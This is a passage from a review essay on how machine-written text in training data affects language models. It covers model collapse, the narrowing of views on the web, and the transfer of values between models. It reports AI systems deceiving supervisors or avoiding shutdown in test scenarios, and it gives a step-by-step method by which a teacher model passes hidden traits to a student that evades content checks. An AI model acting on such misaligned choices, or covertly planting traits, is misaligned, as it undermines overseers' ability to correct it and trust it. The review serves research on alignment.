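The scores distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance, but in the direction opposite to the theory's prediction. Entailed pairs scored higher, which means that the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than the theory allows. With the sign flipped, the test worked better for models that predicted text better, and it improved during training. In one model, performance on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens. Sentence pairs that depended on "and" or "or" were an exception and followed the original theory.

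Merrill and colleagues suspected that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers do. To check, they took groups of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, and looked for groups where the first five sentences entail the sixth. They found this in 0.24% of groups from Wikipedia, 0.5% from Yelp reviews and 1.9% from one news collection. On their assumptions, a Gricean speaker would write such a sentence less than 0.005% of the time.

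About 44% of the examples they inspected were repetitions, often for emphasis, and 36% were summaries or conclusions. One diner complained at length that a restaurant's oysters were watery and too salty, then added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters," which readers already knew from the complaint.

One possible explanation is that writers repeat things in case readers miss them. The researchers tried a version of the test that cancels out this effect, but the result was still reversed. They think it more likely that writers give reasons before a conclusion to make it easier to take in, even if the conclusion then adds nothing new. This doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" behave differently. Some of the models' probability estimates might also be wrong, since models tend to copy text they have just seen and may therefore overestimate $p(yy)$.

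If models learn about entailment partly from people's habits of repeating and concluding, machine-written text could change what they learn if its habits are different. NVIDIA's prompt for a condensed version of a web page should remove repetition and weaken the flipped pattern. A model that ends every answer with a summary would probably strengthen it. A direct test would train one copy of a model on human pages and another on rephrased versions of the same pages, then compare their scores on the same sentence pairs. Neither entailment paper includes such a test. According to the later paper, the theory may fit models less well after training on human feedback. Such models write much of today's synthetic data.

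### Chains of learners

More evidence about machine-written corpora comes from research on how human languages change. In iterated learning, each person learns a small artificial language from what the previous person produced, and then produces examples for the next. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied this research to models that train on model output.

The central theorem dates from 2007 and is due to Griffiths and Kalish. Each learner begins with a prior $\pi(h)$, which states how probable each possible language $h$ is before the learner has heard anything. The learner hears some data $d$, updates these probabilities with Bayes's rule, picks a language at random according to the result, and speaks it to the next learner. Over many generations, the probability of finding a given language in the chain approaches its prior probability, whatever language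 the chain started with. Once the speakers' languages follow the prior, the learners' languages do too:

$$\sum_h \pi(h) \sum_d p(d \mid h)\, p(h' \mid d) = \sum_d p(d)\, p(h' \mid d) = \pi(h')$$

For example, suppose that learners start out 80% confident that the past tense of "wring" is "wringed" and 20% confident that it is "wrung". Each learner hears the previous one use the verb once, with a 10% chance of a slip. If the first speaker's form is "wrung", the chance that a later learner's form is "wringed" is 37% after one generation, 77% after five and 80% after ten. If the first speaker's form is "wringed", the chance falls from 100% to the same 80%. When each learner hears the verb three times, the change from "wrung" is slower, with a 41% chance of "wringed" after five generations and 61% after ten, but the chance still ends up at 80%.

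In Riis's model of loss by chance, a word's share has no tendency to move in either direction. In this model, the learners' bias determines where the chain ends up, and what the first speaker knew or meant eventually makes no difference. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result in people, each of whom learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Within four generations the chains had settled on a rising straight line, whatever relation they had started with.

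Language models aren't Bayesian learners of this kind, and Guo and colleagues claim only that the two processes have a similar structure. The theorem also assumes that each learner receives only the previous learner's output. New human text in every generation would repeatedly move the chain back toward human language.

In a 2015 study, Kirby and colleagues found that languages degenerate if people only learn them and pass them on. The easiest language to learn uses the same word for many things, but it is of little use. When people also had to communicate with the language, it became compositional, meaning that parts of an expression stood for parts of its meaning. Guo and colleagues asked whether language models need a similar pressure.

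### Ten generations with and without a reader

The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. They kept all the text in one version of the experiment and a random 70% of it in another. In the third, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and how well a summary preserved its content, and the researchers kept the 70% with the best scores.

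They measured whether sentences with similar meanings also had similar structures. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" both describe a giver, a gift and a recipient, and both use the same grammatical pattern, so a pair like this raises the score. The score is a correlation between differences in meaning and differences in form. It averaged 0.43 in three collections of human text. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were:

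| Generation | All text kept | Random 70% kept | Best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |

The unfiltered text first became more systematic and then much less so. Guo and colleagues argue that learning favours regular patterns at first, but without any pressure to communicate it eventually wears down the distinctions that make a language useful. To test whether the early rise came only from cleaning up messy human text, they also started with artificial text that was already regular. The score still rose, though only from 0.52 to 0.54, before it fell.

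Randomly removing the same amount of text made almost no difference, so the task-based filter seems to have helped by keeping passages from which a reader could recover the content. In Merrill and colleagues' terms, the filter took the place of the listener whom a Gricean speaker tries to inform, although no writer was trying to inform anyone. But the scoring model had learned its language from human text, so the experiment doesn't show that models could maintain the structure of a language entirely by themselves.

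The patterns that depend most on a writer's purpose disappeared first. For example, someone might write "It was the lid that leaked" to correct a reader who blames the spout. Patterns like this and rhetorical questions lasted an average of 4.2 generations in the unfiltered text, compared with 8.7 for patterns that depend only on grammar. Over ten generations, the use of irregular verb forms fell by 43% without a filter and still fell by 15% with the task-based filter.

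The findings call for caution because the paper is a preprint about small, older models and its results are unusually neat, with all five predictions coming out as expected. By the third generation, for instance, its models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", which is surprising because every generation started again from a model that had already learned "wrung" from people. The authors also take a flatter curve of word frequencies as a sign that rare words are disappearing, although it would normally mean that words are used more evenly. An independent replication would be useful.

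The bias in this experiment was also partly human, because each round started again from the same model, which had first learned from text written by people. A chain of models trained from scratch on each other's output would not keep returning to that model, and might develop a different bias.

### The writer a model infers

A model also learns what kinds of writers there are, and on Andreas's account it infers from the beginning of a text which kind is writing. If another model wrote the text, the model being trained can still lower its loss by inferring anything that makes the next words more predictable. This could be the kind of person the other model was imitating, the style that model acquired in post-training, or its prompt. For example, after the first line of one of NVIDIA's question-and-answer pages, a model can predict that more questions will follow.

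An imitated writer may be as good as a real one for some purposes, but the difference is more serious when several texts are about the same thing. Suppose that 10% of kettles have a faulty lid, and that half the reviews of those kettles mention a leak, so that 5% of all reviews do. If the first review on a kettle's page mentions a leak, the chance that the second does too is 50%, because both reviewers bought the same faulty product. Now suppose that a script has a model write each review separately, given only the product's name, and that 5% of these reviews also mention a leak. Each review may be coherent, but if the first mentions a leak, the chance that the second does too is still only 5%.

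A model that trains on the script's pages can learn how a disappointed customer writes, but not that one customer's complaint is a reason to expect another, because no real kettle was used by the reviewers and so nothing makes their reviews agree. Putting the earlier reviews into the prompt would make the later ones agree, but only because the script would be copying complaints, not because another customer's lid had leaked.

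If half the reviews come from owners and half from the script, and the wording doesn't distinguish them, the chance of a second complaint after a first is about 16%. If the wording does distinguish them, a model can learn both patterns and predict a second complaint mainly when owners wrote both reviews. Machine-written text may therefore do less damage while it is still recognisable. Models leave a consistent style in text they write but not in text they edit. This makes edited text harder to recognise, but that matters less because it usually has someone's own observations behind it.

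## The narrower range of views in machine-written text

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, tested six common beliefs about how machine-written text is changing the web and found evidence for two of them, that the web is becoming more uniform in meaning and more cheerful. Other researchers have compared models' answers with people's in style (wording and tone), ideas (what a text argues or describes) or values (what it treats as important). A text can be ordinary in one of these respects and unusual in another.

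### Six beliefs about the web

For each of 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, Dolezal and colleagues aimed to sample 10,000 newly archived addresses, with at most one per site, from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. They took the longest paragraph of each page's main text, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on it.

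For each belief, the researchers chose something to measure and checked whether its monthly average rose or fell with the machine-written share:

| Belief | Measurement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas is shrinking | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 |
| Writing is becoming more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 |
| False claims are becoming more common | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 |
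| Individual styles are disappearing | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 |
| Text is longer but has less content | How far a program can compress it | −0.02 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. The researchers measured meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a program calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Machine-written pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages, and their positive sentiment score was 107% higher.

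The 33% difference is small in absolute terms because random web pages have little in common. On a scale where identical texts score 1, pairs of machine-written pages scored 0.0701 and pairs of human-written pages scored 0.0526. The detector found that 35% of pages in mid-2025 were machine-written or machine-assisted. At that share, only about 12% of pairs consist of two such pages, so the average similarity of the whole sample rises by 4%, assuming that mixed pairs are no more alike than human pairs. The change in tone is much larger. Machine-written pages scored 0.70 and human ones 0.34, so the same mixture would raise the average from 0.34 to 0.47.

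These results don't establish that models caused the change, because anything that rose steadily from 2022 to 2025 would correlate with the machine-written share. Comparing machine-written pages directly with human ones avoids that problem, but the two groups may contain different kinds of page. Machine-dominated sites are more often run to make money, as He and colleagues found, and shop pages tend to be cheerful whether a person or a model writes them.

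The four negative results are weak evidence too. With 33 monthly averages, a correlation below about 0.34 isn't significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. The test of factual errors was especially small. GPT-4o-mini picked out up to five checkable claims per page, and 50 people each checked the claims from five pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports a total of roughly 250 sites, or about eight a month. Only claims the checkers could clearly refute counted as errors, so the shop's "The lid leaks after a month" probably wouldn't have counted, because a checker without the kettle can't refute it. Dolezal told 404 Media that AI may be increasing the number of claims that nobody can check.

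The style test may not have measured style very well. The paper's results section describes comparing style embeddings, but its methods section describes counting shared three-character sequences, which depend heavily on a page's topic. In the researchers' survey, 83% of US adults believed that individual styles are giving way to a uniform voice. The study doesn't confirm this belief, but it gives little reason to reject it.

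### Style

*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies that compared human and machine-written text. Most of those that measured vocabulary found it less varied in machine-written text, although two found it more varied. Machine-written text was also more formal, used "I", "but" and "because" less often, and was rarely rude. However, 40 of the studies covered English, 25 used GPT-3.5, and only nine tried more than one prompt. Much of this literature therefore describes how GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote when it was not asked for a particular style.

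Models also change the style of people who write with them. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, and saved the Americans more effort than the Indians.

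When language models edit an essay, they can change its meaning as well as its style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. The students had revised their drafts in response to expert comments, and three models were given the same drafts and comments. The models changed the meaning more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits. The students' changes were slight and went in many directions. One student had written that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps", reversed the comparison so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, and added a hope that people would eventually "truly reap their advantages".

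### Ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. A single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

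As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues use the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same question will be more similar anyway, because they share a topic and usually a format. Even when two answers to the same question expressed clearly different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

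Schaeffer and colleagues also counted metaphors directly. Jiang and colleagues had described models' metaphors for time as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. In a set of answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human answers might be concentrated too, but neither paper has human answers for comparison.

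Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, do make that comparison. They took 195 debates from the *New York Times*, with 1,039 essays by invited contributors, and had five models from different companies answer the same questions. They called an argument unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlapped with it. Since an argument is more likely to have a match in a larger group, they calculated the expected share of unique arguments in a sample of $m$, usually five:

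$$U_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1}}{\binom{n-1}{m-1}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the group and $d_i$ is the number of matches for argument $i$. For example, if two of nine contributors, A and B, make the same argument, a sample of five that includes A has a 50% chance of leaving out B.

By this measure, 65.3% of the people's main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine people argued this, while the others wrote about subjects such as religious purification and the history of advertising.

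The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Kim and colleagues represented each model by a single typical argument, which hides any variation within a model. The newspaper also chose its contributors, presumably so that they would disagree, so nine random readers might have agreed more. But the models' supporting points were also less varied. Among essays with the same main argument, 41% of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

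### Values

An answer can express values without arguing for them. If someone tells a chatbot about a bereavement, it might offer the comfort of faith or say that healing takes time. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several replies to everyday requests and asked which they preferred. The replies differed along two dimensions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs: traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

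In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both dimensions. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all of their answers scored toward secular values and self-expression, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. The study compares what models write with what people like to read, so it doesn't show that people's own answers would express such varied values.

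Training a model to represent many cultures can narrow its answers further. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) had six small open models answer World Values Survey questions as if they were people from 14 countries. The researchers measured diversity as the average difference between answers from people of different countries. Real respondents scored 37.9, and the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. After training on real respondents' answers, the models matched individual respondents better, but their diversity scores fell below 11. For example, when asked how often they attended religious services, the trained models usually gave the most common human answer, which only 39% of people had given.

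### Why common views become more common

Suppose that 40% of people hold one view on a question, 30% a second, 20% a third and 10% a fourth. A model has learned these shares exactly and picks a view in one step. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the shares before rescaling them, which gives about 53, 30, 13 and 3%. The effective number of views summarises the change:

$$N = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

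$H$ is the entropy in bits. Four equally common views would give an effective number of 4. The original shares give 3.6, and the new ones give 2.9. The chance that two randomly chosen texts express the same view rises from 30% to 39%.

But low temperature can't explain most of the results above. Jiang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, although they cut off the least likely tokens. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also used a temperature of 1 for their main results, and found that raising it didn't reliably widen the range of values. A model can choose its words more randomly and still express the same message. The models must already give some views a higher probability, and post-training is a likely reason.

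Suppose judges rate each view in proportion to how common it is, and training multiplies each view's probability by its rating. The four shares again become 53, 30, 13 and 3%, but this time when the model is sampled at a temperature of 1. Sampling it at 0.5 changes them to 72, 23, 5 and 0.3%, and the effective number of views falls to 2.1.

Some evidence suggests that judges prefer typical writing. Kim and colleagues found that programs trained to predict human preferences gave higher scores to common arguments and to essays written by models. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each answer and found that such programs did worse where people's tastes differed. A preference for agreeable answers could also explain the cheerful tone that Dolezal and colleagues measured. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites research in which training models to follow instructions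 made their vocabulary more varied but their sentence structures and meanings less varied. Studies that measure only vocabulary could therefore miss a loss of variety in ideas.

Judges also can't reward a view they never see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled sets of four answers in the usual way, and 60 to 80% of the sets had no answer expressing a given minority view, either traditional values or security.

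Scoring a model by how often it matches individual people creates a similar problem. In the example with four views, a model that always gives the most common view matches 40% of people, while a model that gives each view as often as people hold it matches only 30%, because $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.3$. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will therefore choose one that never gives the other three views.

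The small number of suppliers makes all of this more serious. If a million people each ask a different friend for ideas, the friends' habits will partly cancel out, but if they all ask one model, its habits will show up everywhere. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people who used a model felt more productive, but their ideas as a group became more alike. Using several companies' models may help less than expected because their answers also resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share data sources or train on each other's synthetic text, but the companies don't publish enough detail to check.

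### How much variety a prompt can recover

Models can often produce the missing views when asked. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked models to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. A model that writes the responses together can make each one different from those before it, which it can't do when it writes each one separately.

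Other prompts increase the variety of wording more than the variety of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, a measure of how many independent directions the embeddings varied in rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, although the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%.

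Kim and colleagues found that models can produce varied arguments and still miss many that people make. When they asked for diverse essays, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% of people's. But each model covered only 50 to 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of its new arguments matched none of theirs. These may be good arguments, but they don't preserve views that people actually hold. Together, the five models recovered 98% of the arguments that several people had made and 68% of those that only one person had made, and the arguments they missed were often narrower.

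Even without such prompts, machine writing doesn't always reduce variety, and its effect depends on what it replaces. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) compared articles about the same events in simulated news environments. As its title indicates, imitation by a model could make the coverage more varied but leave out information about sources. One possible reason for the added variety is that human coverage is often already uniform, since many newspapers print the same agency report.

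### When people write like models

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a model. Heavy use of the model was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Participants chose how much to use it, so people without a strong opinion may have relied on it more. The experiment with the 2021 essays doesn't have this weakness.

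Other evidence comes from text that people publish under their own names. Models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026, according to an analysis that Abdulhai and colleagues cite. Those reviews' scores were a full point higher on average, and they focused less on a paper's clarity and significance. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that petitions became modestly more positive after the platform added a writing tool. *Detecting Effects of AI-Mediated Communication on Language Complexity and Sentiment* (2025) found that the share of social media posts that were strongly positive rose from 4.4% in 2020 to 8.1% in 2024. That comparison is weak because 2020 was the first year of the pandemic and the later sample was far smaller.

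In all of these cases, a model may have written some of the words. Abdulhai and colleagues also cite Yakura and colleagues (2024), who found that people have begun to adopt models' language patterns in speech. If so, even text that someone writes unaided can contain those patterns, and filtering a corpus with a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't remove them.

It also makes human text harder to use as a standard of comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three of the prompts, to find out how people respond. They suspected that most of the answers came from language models and didn't use them.

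## How values pass from machine-written text to later models

A language model can pick up values from machine-written text in three ways. It can learn views that the text openly expresses, including views about how AI systems behave. It can also take on a preference of the model that wrote the text, even if the text never mentions that preference. And when models train on each other's output for several generations, a value can shift a little each time until it is far from the original. Researchers have run experiments on all three, mostly with small models.

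### Stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. The training text differed only in what it contained about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text from which a program had removed pages that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil, about 9% of the total. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision. In one model's documents the AI does what its developers would want, and in the other's it does not.

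The researchers built the documents around a set of test questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For each of 2,671 questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good option and about 2,800 in which it takes the bad one. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 questions, to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

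All four models then answered the questions as "an AI assistant". The table gives the share of answers in which they chose the bad, or misaligned, action, such as deceiving a supervisor or avoiding shutdown:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most of the AI material | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
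| Web text plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect than the others, and only their effect carried over to new questions. This may be because ordinary web text already contains so many stories about misbehaving machines that a few more make little difference. The result for the filtered text fits that explanation, though the filter also removed other material, and the researchers replaced what was removed with repeated pages. People presumably wrote most of the removed text, so models seem to pick up pessimism about AI from human writing as well as optimism from machine-written stories.

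Andreas's idea that a model infers who is speaking from the beginning of a text may help explain this. If the prompt introduces an AI assistant, the stories affect what sort of character the model predicts the assistant will be.

The effect persisted after the models received identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on the bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. Adding the good stories only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The good stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by at most 4 points.

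One per cent of the corpus came to about two million tokens for each matching question, all favouring the same action. Few subjects on the web get such concentrated, one-sided coverage. The test also measured which of two written options a model picks, and the models' training had included practice on multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right option in such a test might still behave differently when it works alone for hours with access to a computer.

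No person wrote these stories, but the researchers decided in advance what the stories would recommend. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can pass on a chosen value through machine-written text. It doesn't show that web text would pass on values equally well when nobody chose its message.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from text that has nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it with small open models:

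1. A "teacher" model gets a standing instruction, known as a system prompt, to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. A program asks the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers and discards any answer that contains anything else.
3. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings and 100 times each.

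Training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves raised the share of answers in which Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measures how far students' internal representations of images move towards a trait after the students train only on numbers from a teacher model. The representations moved by 5.44% on average when the teacher had the trait, and by −0.08% when the teacher had no special instruction. The shift evidently came from the trait rather than from training on numbers in general.

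A teacher with a fondness for wolves must therefore choose slightly different numbers from one without it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) shows that much of the difference can be in how often each number appears. The researchers counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced every number in the lists with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed most of the order and context in the original lists, but the new lists still passed on 40 to 92% of the effect, across four traits and three versions of a very small model.

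Nief and colleagues describe an explanation proposed by Zur and colleagues. A model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from a much shorter list of internal values, so it cannot raise one token's score without affecting others. Making "owl" more probable might also make "087" more probable, and a student that learns to write "087" more often could then become more likely to write "owl". Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect depends on the few positions where the teacher's instruction changes its prediction. When they left the tokens at those positions out of training, the effect disappeared.

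### Why the teacher and student need the same starting model

If this explanation is right, the trace should pass on a trait only to a student model with similar hidden connections between tokens. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models.

A simplified calculation suggests why a shared start helps. Suppose the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has slightly different weights, $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change that gave it the trait. Let $J$ describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small training step to match them, with step size $\eta$, its weights change by

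$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The product on the right can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the training text is numbers, code or kettle reviews. This guarantee doesn't cover a student that started from different weights, because its outputs depend on its weights in another way.

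This result covers only the direction of the step, and the step may be too small to change any answer. The result also doesn't fully apply to a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because the instruction does not change the teacher's weights.

The condition is less strict for ordinary prose. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites a later finding that natural language can carry a trait between models with different architectures. Models trained on similar human text may share many associations between words, but they are unlikely to share associations between animals and three-digit numbers.

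### A fragile effect

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to them, $BA$, the product of two thin tables of numbers. The width of those tables, called the rank, limits how complicated the addition can be. At rank 2, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers. That share peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

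The system prompt also mattered. The student had trained with Qwen's default prompt, which introduces the model by name. When the researchers removed the prompt for the test, the share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Switching off the trained addition only at the word "Qwen" also removed most of the effect for the animals they tested this way. But with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%. The Llama 3.1 model family showed no effect.

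Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence is strong for the open models they studied. However, Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's training service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose.

Other findings suggest that the usual test could miss some transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares each teacher's trait with many others in the student and finds that a different trait sometimes increases more. Nief and colleagues saw something similar when students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* reports that in chains of models, a trait that reaches the first student fades slowly and is still present in later ones.

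Pretraining a new model on web pages is unlikely to meet the conditions for subliminal learning, because developers usually start with random weights and the pages come from many different models. Post-training a model on answers from an earlier copy of itself comes much closer. Checking those answers for unwanted opinions wouldn't help, because subliminal learning can work through text that contains no opinions, such as lists of numbers.

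### Gender bias in machine-written biographies

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked gender bias through five rounds of training on machine-written text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of biographies for the next round of training.

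The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. In one, the model received the first 30 tokens of a human biography and wrote the rest, about half of the text. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. They also trained the model in two ways, either continuing with the same model or starting each round from a fresh copy.

They then gave the models real biographies and asked them to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. If $d_c$ is the percentage of men in profession $c$ whose profession the model got right, minus the percentage for women, the overall gap is

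$$G = \sqrt{\frac{1}{28}\sum_{c} d_c^2}$$

It is zero if the model recognises men and women equally well in every profession. Training on the human biographies had already raised it from 10.3 to 13.2 points. The later results were:

| Training after the first round | Highest gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, completed biographies | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, whole biographies | 18.8 | 13.5 |
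| Fresh copies, completed biographies | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Fresh copies, whole biographies | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Same model, human biographies only | 12.6 | 12.6 |

Bias grew in three of the four settings with machine-written text, and in the other it grew and then fell back. In the first setting, the gap widened in 20 of the 28 professions. After training on human text, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female ones. After five more rounds, the difference was 43 points. Among software engineers, the bias went from 5 points in favour of women to 6 in favour of men.

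The fall in the second setting probably reflects a decline in the model's abilities rather than a recovery. By then the model scored 24.6% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing. It had also become worse at recognising professions, which would have left it less opportunity to favour men or women in them.

The comparison with human biographies is the most convincing part of the study. The gap stayed between 11 and 13 points after repeated training on those biographies, so repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. The repetition did damage the model's general knowledge, lowering its score on the knowledge test from 42.1% to 34.6%, almost as far as in the first setting, where it fell to 32.1%.

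This weakens Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias increases before the usual signs of model collapse appear. They note that perplexity kept improving, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model predicts its own writing more easily. Their other measures of bias also disagree. One score doubled in the first setting, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped version ended slightly lower than it began. They give no margins of error, and the gap often jumps several points between rounds, so its exact size is uncertain.

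### Political lean in senators' tweets

A political bias can grow, shrink or reverse, depending on its starting point. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained chains of 20 model generations on tweets by US senators. They mixed left-wing and right-wing tweets in five proportions, from all left-wing to all right-wing. In each generation they trained one of four small models on a sample from a growing pool, then added its tweets to the pool along with new human-written ones. A larger language model rated the political lean of the output.

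Strong left-wing and right-wing biases both shrank. Moderately left-wing collections became more left-wing, and moderately right-wing ones ended up leaning left. There were fewer extreme tweets and more neutral ones, while the share of milder partisan tweets stayed about the same.

A single effect could explain all these results. If every chain moved towards a point slightly left of centre, strong left-wing and right-wing biases would both shrink, a very mild left-wing bias would grow, and a mild right-wing bias would cross the centre. The location of the centre depends on the model that did the rating, so ratings from a different model might have shown no reversal. All the data also came from senators, whose tweets are more partisan than most people's.

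Kovač and colleagues found that other properties of the human text affected how much a chain deteriorated. They ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Text with varied vocabulary tended to lose more quality and variety over the generations, and high-quality text tended to lose less. A wide range of meanings also helped preserve quality.

The changes mostly stayed within one kind of text. When the researchers trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, they tested 108 possible effects of the human text on the later output. Of the 36 effects within the same kind of text, 18 were statistically significant. Only 3 of the 72 effects between different kinds were significant, about as many as chance would produce. A shift in machine-written tweets may therefore have little effect on how a model writes an encyclopedia article. The researchers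 measured only quality and variety, and values might spread more easily between kinds of text.

### An example of value drift

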